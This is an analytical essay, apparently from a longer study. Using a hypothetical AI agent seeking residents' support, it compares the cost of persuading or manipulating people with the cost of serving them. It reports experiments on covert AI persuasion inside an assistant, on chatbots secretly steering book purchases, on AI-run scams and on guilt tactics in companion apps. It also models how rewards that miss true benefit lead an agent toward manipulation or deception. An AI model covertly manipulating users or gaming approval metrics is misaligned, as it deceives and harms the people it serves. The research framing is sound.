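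Multiplying the two shares can give the wrong answer, though, because the people who encounter the most politics tend to have the views that are hardest to change, as Velez and colleagues point out. Suppose half the residents follow local politics. Of these, 80% read the agent's message, and 5% of those readers accept it. In the other half, 10% read it, and 30% of those readers accept it. The message changes the minds of 4% of the first half and 3% of the second, or 3.5% of the district. An experiment that showed the message to everyone would find that 17.5% accept it. Multiplying that by the readership of 45% gives nearly 8%, more than twice the real figure.

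### Ordinary campaigns win few votes

In a field experiment, a real campaign contacts a random selection of voters and leaves the others alone as a control group. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier experiments of a similar kind with nine of their own. Their best guess from the earlier experiments is that contact in the last two months before an American general election persuades about one voter in 800. They think the evidence allows for one in 175 at most.

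Kalla and Broockman's own nine experiments, on door-to-door canvassing in 2015 and 2016, also found an average effect of zero. Voters' failure to receive the message can't explain this, because canvassers had spoken to them face to face. Kalla and Broockman think that by the time canvassers reach them, voters have heard all the arguments they care to remember, and that the party label on the ballot settles most of their remaining doubts.

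Contacting voters works better when there is no party label on the ballot. On ballot measures, where people vote on a policy, it moved about 3.2 votes for every hundred contacts. If each contact costs $1, moving a vote costs about $800 in a general election and $31 on a ballot measure. A local vote on the quarry would probably be more like a ballot measure, which improves the agent's prospects. The agent would still have to time the contact well. Campaigns that contacted voters many months before a general election often had an immediate effect, but it had disappeared in the studies that checked again later.

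Advertisements don't do much better, even when people watch them. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) assigned 34,000 people to watch either real campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, across 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions could be due to chance. These were survey experiments, so the figures don't account for people who would have looked away or skipped the advertisement at home.

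Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) included those people by randomising Facebook and Instagram advertisements across Florida ZIP codes in 2018. Users saw the advertisements more than 1.1 million times, though only about one in eleven of those showings was a full view. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was −0.04 percentage points. The standard error was 0.85 points, so the experiment can't rule out a gain of about one point, which would matter in a close race.

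A small average could hide a large effect on a few people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck looked for this and found similarly small effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and from both attack and positive advertisements. But campaigns have sometimes found persuadable groups by experimenting. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in a summary of their research, describe how the canvassing organisation Working America tested its message early in the 2016 campaign and then concentrated on the kinds of voters who had responded. In one state this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual way of choosing whom to visit. Discouraging people from voting may also be easier than converting them. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that research on average effects has neglected what targeted campaigns do to particular groups.

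An agent that wanted to find groups of persuadable voters would first have to pay for experiments. Working America's large field experiments took considerable money and skill, and they identified such voters in only some elections.

### The price of a chatbot conversation

The most detailed estimate of what AI persuasion costs comes from Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 framework paper covers both of Zaller's steps. In their survey experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About five points remained five weeks later. They used this five-point effect for both the chatbot and the video, and worked out the cost of getting someone to chat or watch.

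They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and 55 people did. That is $3.63 per conversation, or about $3.68 including computing. If each conversation raises the chance of support by five percentage points, gaining one supporter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation. They also recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, at an estimated $2.39 per conversation.

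For video, Chen and colleagues used YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals put the price at about $50 per thousand showings in the 2024 election, or five cents each. Viewers at home pay less attention than people in an experiment, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, the lowest 1% and the highest 60%. They used the lowest, which reduced the five-point effect to 0.05 points.

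| Route | Cost per person reached | Assumed gain in support | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisements and payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube video | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

On these figures the chatbot looks cheaper. The version that the Journal of Experimental Political Science published in 2026 has nearly the same range, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

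Computing accounts for about 1% of the $3.68. If it were free, the cost per supporter would fall from $74 to $73. Nearly all the money goes to finding someone who will talk, so cheaper AI models would barely reduce the cost of this kind of persuasion.

### The ranking depends on one assumption

Chen and colleagues cut the video's effect to a hundredth of its size in the survey and left the chatbot's effect uncut. They acknowledge this, and add that people on Prolific engaged with the chatbot more than people who came through Meta, so the full effect may be too generous. The comparison looks very different if both effects shrink by the same proportion:

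| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video, per supporter | Chatbot, per supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 60% (highest expert estimate) | $1.67 | $123 |
| 14% (median expert estimate) | $7 | $526 |
| 1% (lowest expert estimate) | $100 | $7,360 |

The published comparison sets the chatbot's $74 from the top row against the video's $100 from the bottom row. Within any one row, the chatbot costs about 74 times as much as the video, because a conversation costs that much more than a showing. Even if the chatbot keeps its full effect, it is cheaper only when the video keeps less than about 1.4% of its own. At least one of the 12 experts gave an estimate that low, but the median estimate was ten times higher.

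The comparison also makes the chatbot look better by assuming a high price for video advertisements. It uses the campaign professionals' figure of $50 per thousand showings, whereas Google's own figures are $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, video would cost between $5 and $16 per supporter even if only 1% of its effect remained.

Applying exactly the same cut to both would be unfair, though, because a video can play with nobody watching, while someone who types replies to a chatbot is giving it at least some attention. The chatbot should therefore keep a larger share of its effect, but probably not 74 times larger. Many of the conversations that Chen and colleagues bought were also very short. They counted anyone who typed even one message, while the typical participant in their experiments typed four. Of the 102 people who were paid to chat, only 73 sent a second message. Counting just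 those 73 raises the cost per supporter from $53 to about $73, before any cut to the effect.

Newer models narrow the cost gap but don't close it. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues ran in August 2025 and reported in 2026, AI conversations were 1.5 to 2.3 times as effective as campaign videos. If the chatbot's cost per supporter fell by the same factors, it would still cost 32 to 49 times as much.

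The absolute prices are much less reliable than these ratios. If campaigns could win votes for $7 each, field experiments should find large effects from advertising, but they don't. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest estimate with this in mind, because experts tend to overrate persuasion. They also count someone as a "persuaded voter" if that person agrees with a policy in a survey. Changing that person's vote for a candidate would presumably cost more.

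The number of people an agent can reach is a limit, as well as money. Meta showed the paid invitation to 8,253 people, and 73 of them, less than 1%, sent a second message. If the quarry agent did equally well in a district of 200,000, it would get about 1,770 conversations. A five-point gain in support among those people would add 88 supporters, far fewer than the 10,000 it needs. A larger budget wouldn't solve this problem, because the agent would already have invited every resident.

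### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

An AI that people already use every day doesn't have to pay for their attention. It could wait for a suitable moment in an ordinary conversation and slip in an argument. Velez and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2026. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

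After four weeks, once people were used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. They secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end of the eight weeks, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

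The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the conversation moved it by 21 points.

The difference arose partly because people rarely saw the subject mentioned. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the treated group. After five weeks, two-thirds of that group had seen no mention of it, even though the researchers had chosen the subject because it comes up easily and were paying people to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 60% of the group had encountered the subject at least once. Other subjects would have been harder, since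 abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Allowing for the people who never received an argument raises the estimate to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were probably too brief. A typical one was 54 words long, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. Both models were capable of more, since in a separate test each substantially changed people's views on basic income in one open conversation.

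Someone has to provide the ordinary conversations that contain the hidden arguments. About 1,150 people in the treated group completed the final survey, so a 1-point effect means 11 or 12 changed minds. The group had 92,308 conversations, or roughly 8,000 for each mind changed. At five cents per conversation, the computing would cost about $400 per changed mind. A company that already runs a popular assistant has covered this cost through its normal business, but a resource-limited agent starting from nothing would have to serve people roughly 8,000 times to change one opinion.

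The treated group was also more likely than people who had the ordinary assistant throughout to think that the assistant was biased and that it was trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations. These differences were small, and the treated group trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and used it about as often during the experiment. But the persuasive effect was small too, and if as many users left as changed their minds, the company would lose a customer for every opinion it changed.

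A company could try to persuade users more forcefully, but they would notice it more easily. Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be an attempt at persuasion than a chat about autumn. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon reported it.

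The effect of 0.034 may not be the most that hidden persuasion can achieve. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions restrained, and they did not train the models to persuade or give them biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only a month and knew the study might show them persuasive material. An assistant that someone has relied on for years might have more influence. In other respects, the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, payment kept people talking, and the added news stories gave the assistant openings. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a divisive subject or in a prominent election.

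People occasionally raise politics themselves, which gives an assistant a natural opportunity to influence them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about one in 10,000. Even so, a very large service could reach many people this way, and a small effect on them could decide a close election.

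### How people react to being approached

An agent without its own audience has to approach people, and many of them dislike hearing from an AI. In their experiment, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people in the United States and Britain to rate descriptions of campaign outreach. People rated the outreach 0.5 to 0.6 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale when it came from a chatbot instead of a human. They were also more inclined to avoid campaigns in future, by 0.38 points in the United States and 0.50 in Britain. Openly trying to persuade people, rather than offering them information, had a similar effect on future avoidance.

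Yet people were just as willing to take part with a chatbot as with a human. Disapproval may therefore do little to prevent a first conversation and have more effect on later ones, once people have learned to stay away. Stating the aim of persuading made British respondents slightly less willing to take part. The drop in the United States was similar but could have been due to chance.

British survey respondents who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing than other respondents to talk to the AI chatbot. If that holds outside a survey, an AI could reach some people who would turn away a canvasser.

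People's stated willingness is a poor guide to what they will do, though. The average answer in both countries was just below the middle of the scale, which made people seem nearly undecided. But when Chen and colleagues showed people an actual invitation that came with a dollar, more than 99% did not have even a two-message conversation.

### Where reaching people costs almost nothing

Fraud by mass message escapes most of these limits. Another message costs the sender very little, and the fraudster doesn't need any particular person to respond. The quarry agent needs 10,000 supporters in one district, whereas a fraudster can profit from a handful of victims anywhere. Messages pay for themselves whenever the response rate is above a very low threshold:

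**lowest response rate that pays = cost per message ÷ gain per victim**

In the earlier invented example, a spammer paid $100 to send a million messages. At that price, a fraud that takes $1,000 from each victim covers its sending costs with one victim per ten million messages. A political message with the same success rate, sent once to each of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States, would win over about 26 people.

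Besides sending messages, a fraudster may need to keep a conversation going when someone replies, and until recently that took a person's time. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) estimated how much AI could save. They had 33 people debate with GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. Its most persuasive version, which combined personal details with invented statistics, cost less than half a cent per debate. They calculated that replacing human workers with this version would make large scam operations 28 to 45 times as cost-effective, and state influence campaigns 147 times as cost-effective.

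These multiples depend on a rough comparison of wages with computing costs, and they leave out the cost of reaching people. The 33 participants spent an average of an hour and 45 minutes on a research website, and no fraudster can count on that much attention. Timm and colleagues write that $100 would pay for debates with about 300,000 people, but at their own price of $0.00449 per debate for the most persuasive version, it would pay for about 22,000. The evidence that this version persuades people better is also weak, because the study had so few participants. It moved people in its direction 51% of the time, compared with 32% for a written human argument, with margins of error of about 17 points either way.

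The saving on labour is probably real, but it can't reduce an operation's other costs. If wages make up half of a scam's costs, replacing every worker for free would only halve the cost per victim. The other half goes on obtaining contacts, getting past filters and moving the money, which don't become 28 times cheaper along with the conversation.

Cheaper conversation changes which replies are worth pursuing. If a fraudster stands to gain $1,000, spending $5 of a worker's time makes sense only if the chance of success is at least one in 200. If an AI can hold the conversation for half a cent, a chance of one in 200,000 is enough. A fraudster with an AI can therefore afford to pursue people who will almost certainly never pay. This would waste many more people's time for each additional victim and give everyone more practice at recognising fraud.

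Cheap messages also help honest senders. At the same price per message, a clinic can remind patients about appointments, and a shop can tell people about something they would be glad to buy. Suppose an honest seller also charges $1,000 but spends $600 on the product. It keeps $400 per sale, so it needs one buyer in four million messages to break even, compared with the fraudster's one victim in ten million. Both rates are tiny, and the fraudster's is lower because it doesn't have to supply the product. That advantage lasts only until filters, banks or the police intervene, while the honest seller can go back to the same customers next month.

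## Votes, sales and continued use: the two routes to the same result

The honest seller and the fraudster both want a $1,000 payment, so their costs are easy to compare. Real studies rarely allow such a direct comparison. Some researchers have measured how many votes public money wins and others how many votes messages win, but hardly anyone has tested both on the same people. We can still choose one result, use separate studies to estimate what each route to it costs, and ask whether the gap is too wide for the differences between the studies to explain.

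### What public money buys in votes

Politicians generally believe that spending money on people wins their votes. This is hard to check because the politicians most at risk of losing also try hardest to get money for their districts, which can hide the effect of spending on votes. Levitt and Snyder (1995), in *The Impact of Federal Spending on House Election Outcomes*, avoided this problem by using federal spending elsewhere in the same state, which tends to rise and fall with a district's own spending but should have little to do with how strong the local challenger is. They found that an extra $100 per resident was worth as much as 2% of the vote to the sitting member of Congress.

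If every resident voted, spending $100 per resident to gain 2% of the vote would come to $100 ÷ 0.02 = $5,000 per vote. But the money is spread over all residents, including children and adults who don't vote. If 36 in every 100 residents vote, the price is $5,000 ÷ 0.36, or about $13,900, close to the $14,000 that others quote from the final version of the study. The method may make spending look more effective than it is, since a new road in the next district can directly please voters in this one. Levitt and Snyder also found that only spending other than transfers gained votes. Transfers, which the government pays straight to people, had no effect.

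Disaster aid is a transfer, and it did affect turnout in Florida. Four hurricanes struck the state in the 12 weeks before the November 2004 presidential election, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid households there more than $1.2 billion. In *Voter Partisanship and the Effect of Distributive Spending on Political Participation* (2012), Jowei Chen matched aid applications to voting records and compared approved with rejected applicants among 268,752 registered Democrats and Republicans. Among Republicans who had not voted in 2002, aid raised turnout from 50.8% to 52.9%. The average award was $682, so each additional Republican voter cost $682 ÷ 0.021, or about $32,500. Awards in the last week before the election raised turnout by 5.1 points, which lowers the cost per additional voter to about $13,400.

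Those are the prices for the most responsive people. Aid raised turnout by only 0.7 points among Republicans who had voted in 2002, about two-thirds of the Republicans who received it. Across both groups, the average gain was about 1.1 points, at a price of roughly $63,000. Aid also made Democrats slightly less likely to vote, apparently because it made them less eager to remove President Bush, which lowers the price of changing the result. On the other hand, $1.2 billion shared among the approved households comes to about $2,700 each, four times the average award among these voters. An earlier draft, which Good Authority's *Did the Bush Administration Buy Votes with FEMA Aid?* (2008) quotes, put the price at $16,800 among core Republicans. The evidence that aid changed turnout is stronger than the evidence for any of these prices, because aid that FEMA approved after the election had no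 relation to who had voted.

The best evidence that government transfers win support comes from Uruguay. In April 2005, a new left-wing government launched an anti-poverty programme called PANES, which enrolled nearly a tenth of the country's households. A family with two children received about $89.50 a month in cash and food credit. Officials determined eligibility with a score that predicted household income, and neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew the formula, so whether a household near the cutoff qualified was close to chance. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2009) reports a survey of 1,942 households near the cutoff, taken about 18 months into the programme. Support for the government was 11 to 14 points higher among recipients, on a scale that gave full marks for rating it "better" than the previous government and half marks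 for "the same".

Eighteen payments of $89.50 come to $1,611. Dividing by 0.11 gives a price of nearly $15,000 per new supporter. About 84% of recipients called the new government better, compared with 64% of the others. If only people who gave that answer count as supporters, the 20-point difference gives a price of about $8,000 each, or less if other adults in the household also changed their minds.

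Manacorda and colleagues decline to calculate a cost per vote themselves, because survey answers are not votes and the programme may have lost the government some support among the better-off people whose taxes paid for it. But according to MercoPress (2009), their first draft put the cost of one percentage point of support at about 0.9% of the government's yearly social spending.

All these prices are far above the $31 to $800 that persuasion cost per vote or supporter, and the public spending figures would be considerably higher in today's dollars. Even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of five, persuasion would still win votes for less.

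### How long the support lasts

Transfers have a more lasting effect. About three months after PANES ended in December 2007, Manacorda and colleagues found that former recipients were still 8 to 12 points more supportive than the others, so roughly three-quarters or more of the effect remained. In the expert-persuader experiments, only about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months.

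The comparison slightly favors the transfers, because three months is a shorter wait. Former recipients were also more likely to still receive a food card, but the difference in support was still about 8 points after the researchers excluded those who did. Higher incomes alone don't explain the difference, because former recipients' incomes had fallen back to the level of everyone else's.

Manacorda and colleagues think people took the payments as evidence of how the government would treat households like theirs in future. Such evidence is still relevant after the payments stop. They can't rule out gratitude, which would also fade slowly. Support can last for years in other settings too. According to a summary by the political scientist Zucco, relief spending after major floods in Germany raised the governing party's vote at the next election and, by less, at the one after that. The effect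 had disappeared by the third election.

This matters a good deal to an agent that needs support for 20 years, but it doesn't close the price gap. Suppose the quarry agent pays $74 to win a supporter through a chatbot and has to pay it again every three months to win that person back. Over 20 years, that would cost 80 × $74, or about $5,900, which is still below the lowest price from Uruguay. This assumes that the eightieth conversation works as well as the first.

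### Benefits that won no votes

In some places the giver got nothing in return. Uganda's government invited groups of young adults in the country's poor north to apply for money to start a trade such as carpentry or tailoring. In 2008 it chose 265 of 535 eligible groups at random and gave them grants averaging $382 per person, about a year's income. Four years later, members of those groups were earning 38% more than members of the groups that weren't chosen.

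In *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?*, Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2017) asked people with and without grants how they had voted in the 2011 election. Of those without grants, 88% said they had voted to re-elect the president. The figure was 4 points lower among those chosen for grants, who were also almost twice as likely to have joined or worked for the opposition. If the drop is real, spending about $2 million on 5,460 people lost the government around 220 votes. In the version published in 2018, Blattman and colleagues were more cautious, reporting that recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party and slightly more likely to campaign and vote for its opponents.

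They suggest that people with money of their own no longer had to trade votes for favours. This is a guess made after the results came in, and they offer other explanations, such as recipients crediting foreign donors with the programme. The guess would explain why recipients changed how they voted and campaigned more than which party they said they preferred. If it is right, serving people may not always win them over. An agent that wants obedience may find that people obey less once it has helped them, because they no longer need it.

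Who gets the credit seems to matter as well. De La O's *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* found that early enrolment in Mexico's cash programme Progresa raised turnout and the governing party's vote share in 2000. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, disagree. They ran a very large experiment on one programme, reanalysed earlier studies of another with corrected data, and found no effect on support for incumbents from either. They argue that voters had no reason to thank one party in particular, because fixed rules decided who benefited and all the major parties had backed the laws. PANES, by contrast, was a single government's heavily advertised project.

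People also reward help they can see. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) reports that American voters reward spending on relief after a disaster but on average do not respond to spending on preparation beforehand. If the quarry agent installs filters that keep the dust down, nobody will know which children would otherwise have developed asthma. It would probably win more support by treating children after they develop it. And a service can annoy the people it is meant for. *Do voters reward service delivery?* reports that a Liberian school reform reduced the vote share of the responsible party's presidential candidate by 3 percentage points.

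### Why votes are a hard test for serving

Serving may look worst when the goal is votes. Because the ballot is secret, a government can't make a payment depend on how someone votes, so it has to pay everyone who qualifies. Of every 100 households on PANES, about 64 would have preferred the government anyway and 16 did not prefer it even with the money, so the government paid 100 households to gain 20 supporters. A campaign wastes most of its messages in the same way, but each wasted message costs a dollar or less, compared with $1,611 for a wasted transfer.

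A trade avoids most of this waste. Suppose the quarry agent offers $500 to each household that signs an agreement to accept the quarry, and 60 households in 100 sign, 20 of which would have signed for nothing. The agent pays 60 × $500 = $30,000 for 40 extra signatures, or $750 each. If it had to pay all 100 households whether they signed or not, the same 40 signatures would cost $1,250 each. The numbers are invented, but the saving is general: the agent no longer pays the people who refuse. It also learns what its offer is worth to them, which a government learns only at the next election, if at all. (Paying for consent in this way is lawful in some settings and bribery in others.)

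### Steering a purchase

Sales are a fairer test, because nobody in a shop gets the goods without paying. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American ebook readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The chatbot either listed the sponsored books first in neutral words or actively promoted them.

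| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Share choosing one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |

Position alone had very little effect, but the persuasive chatbot redirected about 34 more shoppers in every 100 than the neutral one did. If a whole conversation costs five cents, each additional redirected choice costs about 15 cents. The extra cost is actually lower, because the shop would pay for most of the conversation anyway.

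A seller can also win shoppers' choices by giving them a discount, and the experiment shows roughly what this would cost. In a trial run, Salvi and colleagues offered people $2 instead of the book they had chosen, and almost everyone took the cash. Nearly all of them therefore valued the book at less than $2, and hardly anyone can have preferred one book to another by more than that. A seller who gave $2 to everyone choosing a sponsored book should win nearly all of them. About 27 in 100 would have chosen one anyway, so the seller would pay up to $200 for 73 extra choices, or about $2.70 each. A smaller discount might work nearly as well, so $2.70 is an upper limit. Persuasion is still cheaper unless a discount of a few cents would be enough.

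The main reason is that people came to the shop's chatbot to choose a book, so every conversation gave it a chance to persuade them, whereas the assistant that covertly argued about basic income rarely got one. The shoppers also had little at stake, because the search tool had picked books that matched their request, and a reader loses almost nothing by choosing the second-best novel. Salvi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the result would hold for electronics or financial products, where a bad choice does more harm.

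Deception did not make the persuasion cheaper. The chatbot told to hide its aim led only about 14 more shoppers in 100 to choose a sponsored book than the neutral version did, so each redirected choice cost about two and a half times as much as it did without the instruction to hide. The openly labelled chatbot did better than the hidden one, and not significantly worse than the one that neither hid nor announced its aim. But labelling didn't make the advice honest. In all three versions the models praised the sponsored books, which the researchers had picked at random, and added doubts and warnings to the others. Shoppers were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot had criticised the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests why the labels failed. They identified the sponsored books but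 didn't disclose that the criticism of the other books was part of the promotion. Labels on the manipulative tactics worked much better in the experiment by Smith and colleagues.

Persuasion did not make people want a book more, either. Participants could keep their book or take $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. So the chatbot moved sales from one title to another without adding any. If every publisher paid for this persuasion, the effects would largely cancel out, and only the chatbot's owner would be sure to gain. A better book, or a recommendation that suited the reader better, should raise the share of people who keep their book.

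After the researchers explained which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions, or about one in seven of those who had kept it. On the search page, the share fell by about 1 point, which could have been chance. A shop that gets caught would therefore lose some sales, but most buyers would still keep their book. The experiment covered a single visit, so it did not test whether people would trust the shop again.

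### Keeping people talking

A companion app, which offers its users an AI friend or partner, earns more the longer they stay. It can be good company, or it can make them feel guilty when they say goodbye. The second method costs a few words. Its real price is the users it drives away, and one can work out how many it can afford to lose:

**highest tolerable chance of losing the user = extra minutes gained ÷ minutes the user would otherwise still have spent**

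Suppose an app makes people feel guilty about leaving, and this plea keeps each of them for another five minutes. If a user would have spent half an hour a day on the app for another 200 days, driving that user away loses 6,000 minutes. The plea therefore reduces total use if it makes more than one in 1,200 such users leave for good. If users would have spent only another 30 minutes on the app before deleting it, the plea increases total use unless it drives away more than one in six. On these invented numbers, guilt is more likely to increase total use among people who are already leaving than among loyal users.

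Such pressure drives away more users when they notice it. The hidden arguments about basic income hardly changed how often people used the assistant, though the researchers were paying them to use it. In the bookshop experiment, participants were more satisfied with the chatbots, including those that were steering them, than with the search page. Neither experiment involved a plea to stay, which is much harder to overlook than a slanted book review.

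Serving people keeps them coming back if they have a recurring need, such as a tax form every spring. At a few cents per answer, serving them is probably affordable wherever the need exists. But good help can also end the need for help. A tutor who teaches a child to read loses a pupil. Similarly, Uganda's government may have lost supporters by making them less dependent on it. An app judged only by hours of use gets no credit for helping people so well that they no longer need it.

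### The two routes side by side

The prices below come from different countries, years and methods, so only the large differences mean much.

| Result | Cost by serving | Cost by influence | Durability | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more vote or supporter | $8,000–$15,000 in Uruguay; about $13,000–$63,000 in the United States; no gain in Uganda | About $31 on a ballot measure or $800 in a general election, at $1 per contact; $48–$74 by chatbot | Serving: at least months, sometimes several years. Influence: mostly gone within months | Good on the effects, rough on the prices |
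| One more choice of a particular book | At most about $2.70, by discount | About 15 cents, by chatbot | Serving: not measured. Influence: about one in seven keepers gave the book up once they knew | One large experiment with low stakes; the discount price is an inference |
| Continued use | A few cents per useful answer | A few words, plus the users it drives away | Serving: as long as the need returns. Influence: depends on whether users notice | Weak; mostly arithmetic |

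The costs in the table are the agent's, and they leave out most of the effects of serving people. The $63,000 spent per extra vote in Florida paid for about 92 awards to households with storm damage. Ninety-one of those households would have voted or stayed home just the same without the money, but they still had it for their repairs. The $800 spent per vote won by canvassing pays for 800 conversations, most of which change little for the people involved.

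In Uganda, where a cost per vote can't be calculated, the people chosen for grants were earning about $10.60 more a month after four years. That extra income covers a $382 grant in about three years. Anyone choosing on behalf of the recipients should subtract such gains from the cost before dividing by the number of votes. If households in Florida valued their aid at 90 cents for every dollar FEMA spent, the net cost of that extra vote would be $6,300. An agent that cares only about the vote has no reason to subtract the gains, so it would count the full $63,000.

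## When a cost difference becomes an incentive to manipulate

What an agent counts as a cost or a gain depends on what it is rewarded for, and a third position in the dispute starts from this point. On this view, manipulation may well be cheaper than service, but an agent has no incentive to manipulate anyone unless doing so raises its reward. A shortage of resources matters only if it leaves the agent unable to serve people but still able to manipulate them.

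### Reward comes before cost

Suppose the quarry agent provides an amount *s* of service and an amount *m* of manipulation. It earns *a* for each unit of service and *b* for each unit of manipulation. Its designers may not want any manipulation, but *b* is positive whenever they count signatures without asking how the agent got them. Both routes get harder the further the agent takes them. Service costs 4*s*² ÷ 2 and manipulation costs *m*² ÷ 2, so service costs four times as much as the same amount of manipulation. The agent also expects to lose *p* for each unit of manipulation, through fines, lost trust or retraining:

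**net reward = *a* × *s* + *b* × *m* − 4*s*² ÷ 2 − *m*² ÷ 2 − *p* × *m***

The agent does best by using each route until a little more of it would cost as much as it earns. It therefore chooses *s* = *a* ÷ 4 and *m* = *b* − *p*, or *m* = 0 if the penalty *p* is larger than *b*.

| What earns a reward | *a* | *b* | *p* | Service | Manipulation | Share of reward from manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
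| Any support | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 80% |
| Any support, with a penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 44% |
| True benefit only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |

In the bottom row, manipulation still costs a quarter as much as service, but the agent doesn't use it. If an amount *m* of manipulation costs *c* × *m*² ÷ 2, the agent chooses *m* = (*b* − *p*) ÷ *c* when *b* is greater than *p*, and no manipulation otherwise. Halving *c* therefore doubles the amount of manipulation if the agent already has an incentive to manipulate, but doesn't create an incentive if it has none.

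The same formula shows that a fall in cost can outweigh a penalty. If the cost of manipulation falls to a tenth of its old level, a penalty of 0.8 leaves *m* at 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2, twice the amount of manipulation at the old cost with no penalty. Only a penalty at least as large as *b* prevents manipulation at every cost.

The model treats the two routes as separate, so the penalty doesn't increase service. An agent with limited attention would have to take time from one to spend it on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers in this position and found that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. Adding *s* × *m* to the costs above makes the two routes compete in this way. With no penalty, the agent then provides no service and sets *m* to 1. With a penalty of 0.8,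 it gives up manipulation and service returns to 0.25.

### Rewards that miss the benefit

Designers would set *b* to zero if they could, but they see signatures, ratings and hours of use, not benefits. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss the same problem with paying teachers by test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students the answers.

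Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it can be best to pay no bonus. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to neglect care entirely, so the homeowner does better to pay a fixed wage. This assumes the builder will do some work without a bonus, as people do when they take some pleasure in their work. An AI developer might similarly get a more useful system by training it less on user approval, provided the system has learned to be helpful in some other way.

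Some AI safety researchers expect this problem to affect whole economies. They argue that easily measured goals are easier to pursue, so the firms and AI systems that pursue them will outcompete the others and control a growing share of resources. Sceptics reply that this holds only where success depends on people looking at the numbers. A firm that puts revenue growth above everything else can go bankrupt, however good its figures looked. But solvency is also easy to measure, so the same problem arises with a longer-term measure.

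They also disagree about whether an AI trained on short tasks with quick feedback would carry the purpose behind that feedback over to longer tasks, or only what the feedback measured. For example, a system that learned to win approval by the end of a conversation might go on to seek residents' approval over many years, which it could also get through lasting deception. Nobody has settled which is more likely.

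Rewarding true benefit also requires knowing what causes it. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) consider a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. The rule encourages applicants to improve if contributing makes people better programmers. But if good programmers merely tend to contribute more, applicants can raise their scores without getting better, which the researchers call gaming. They prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is as hard as discovering causes. A designer generally can't discover causes from records of who signed.

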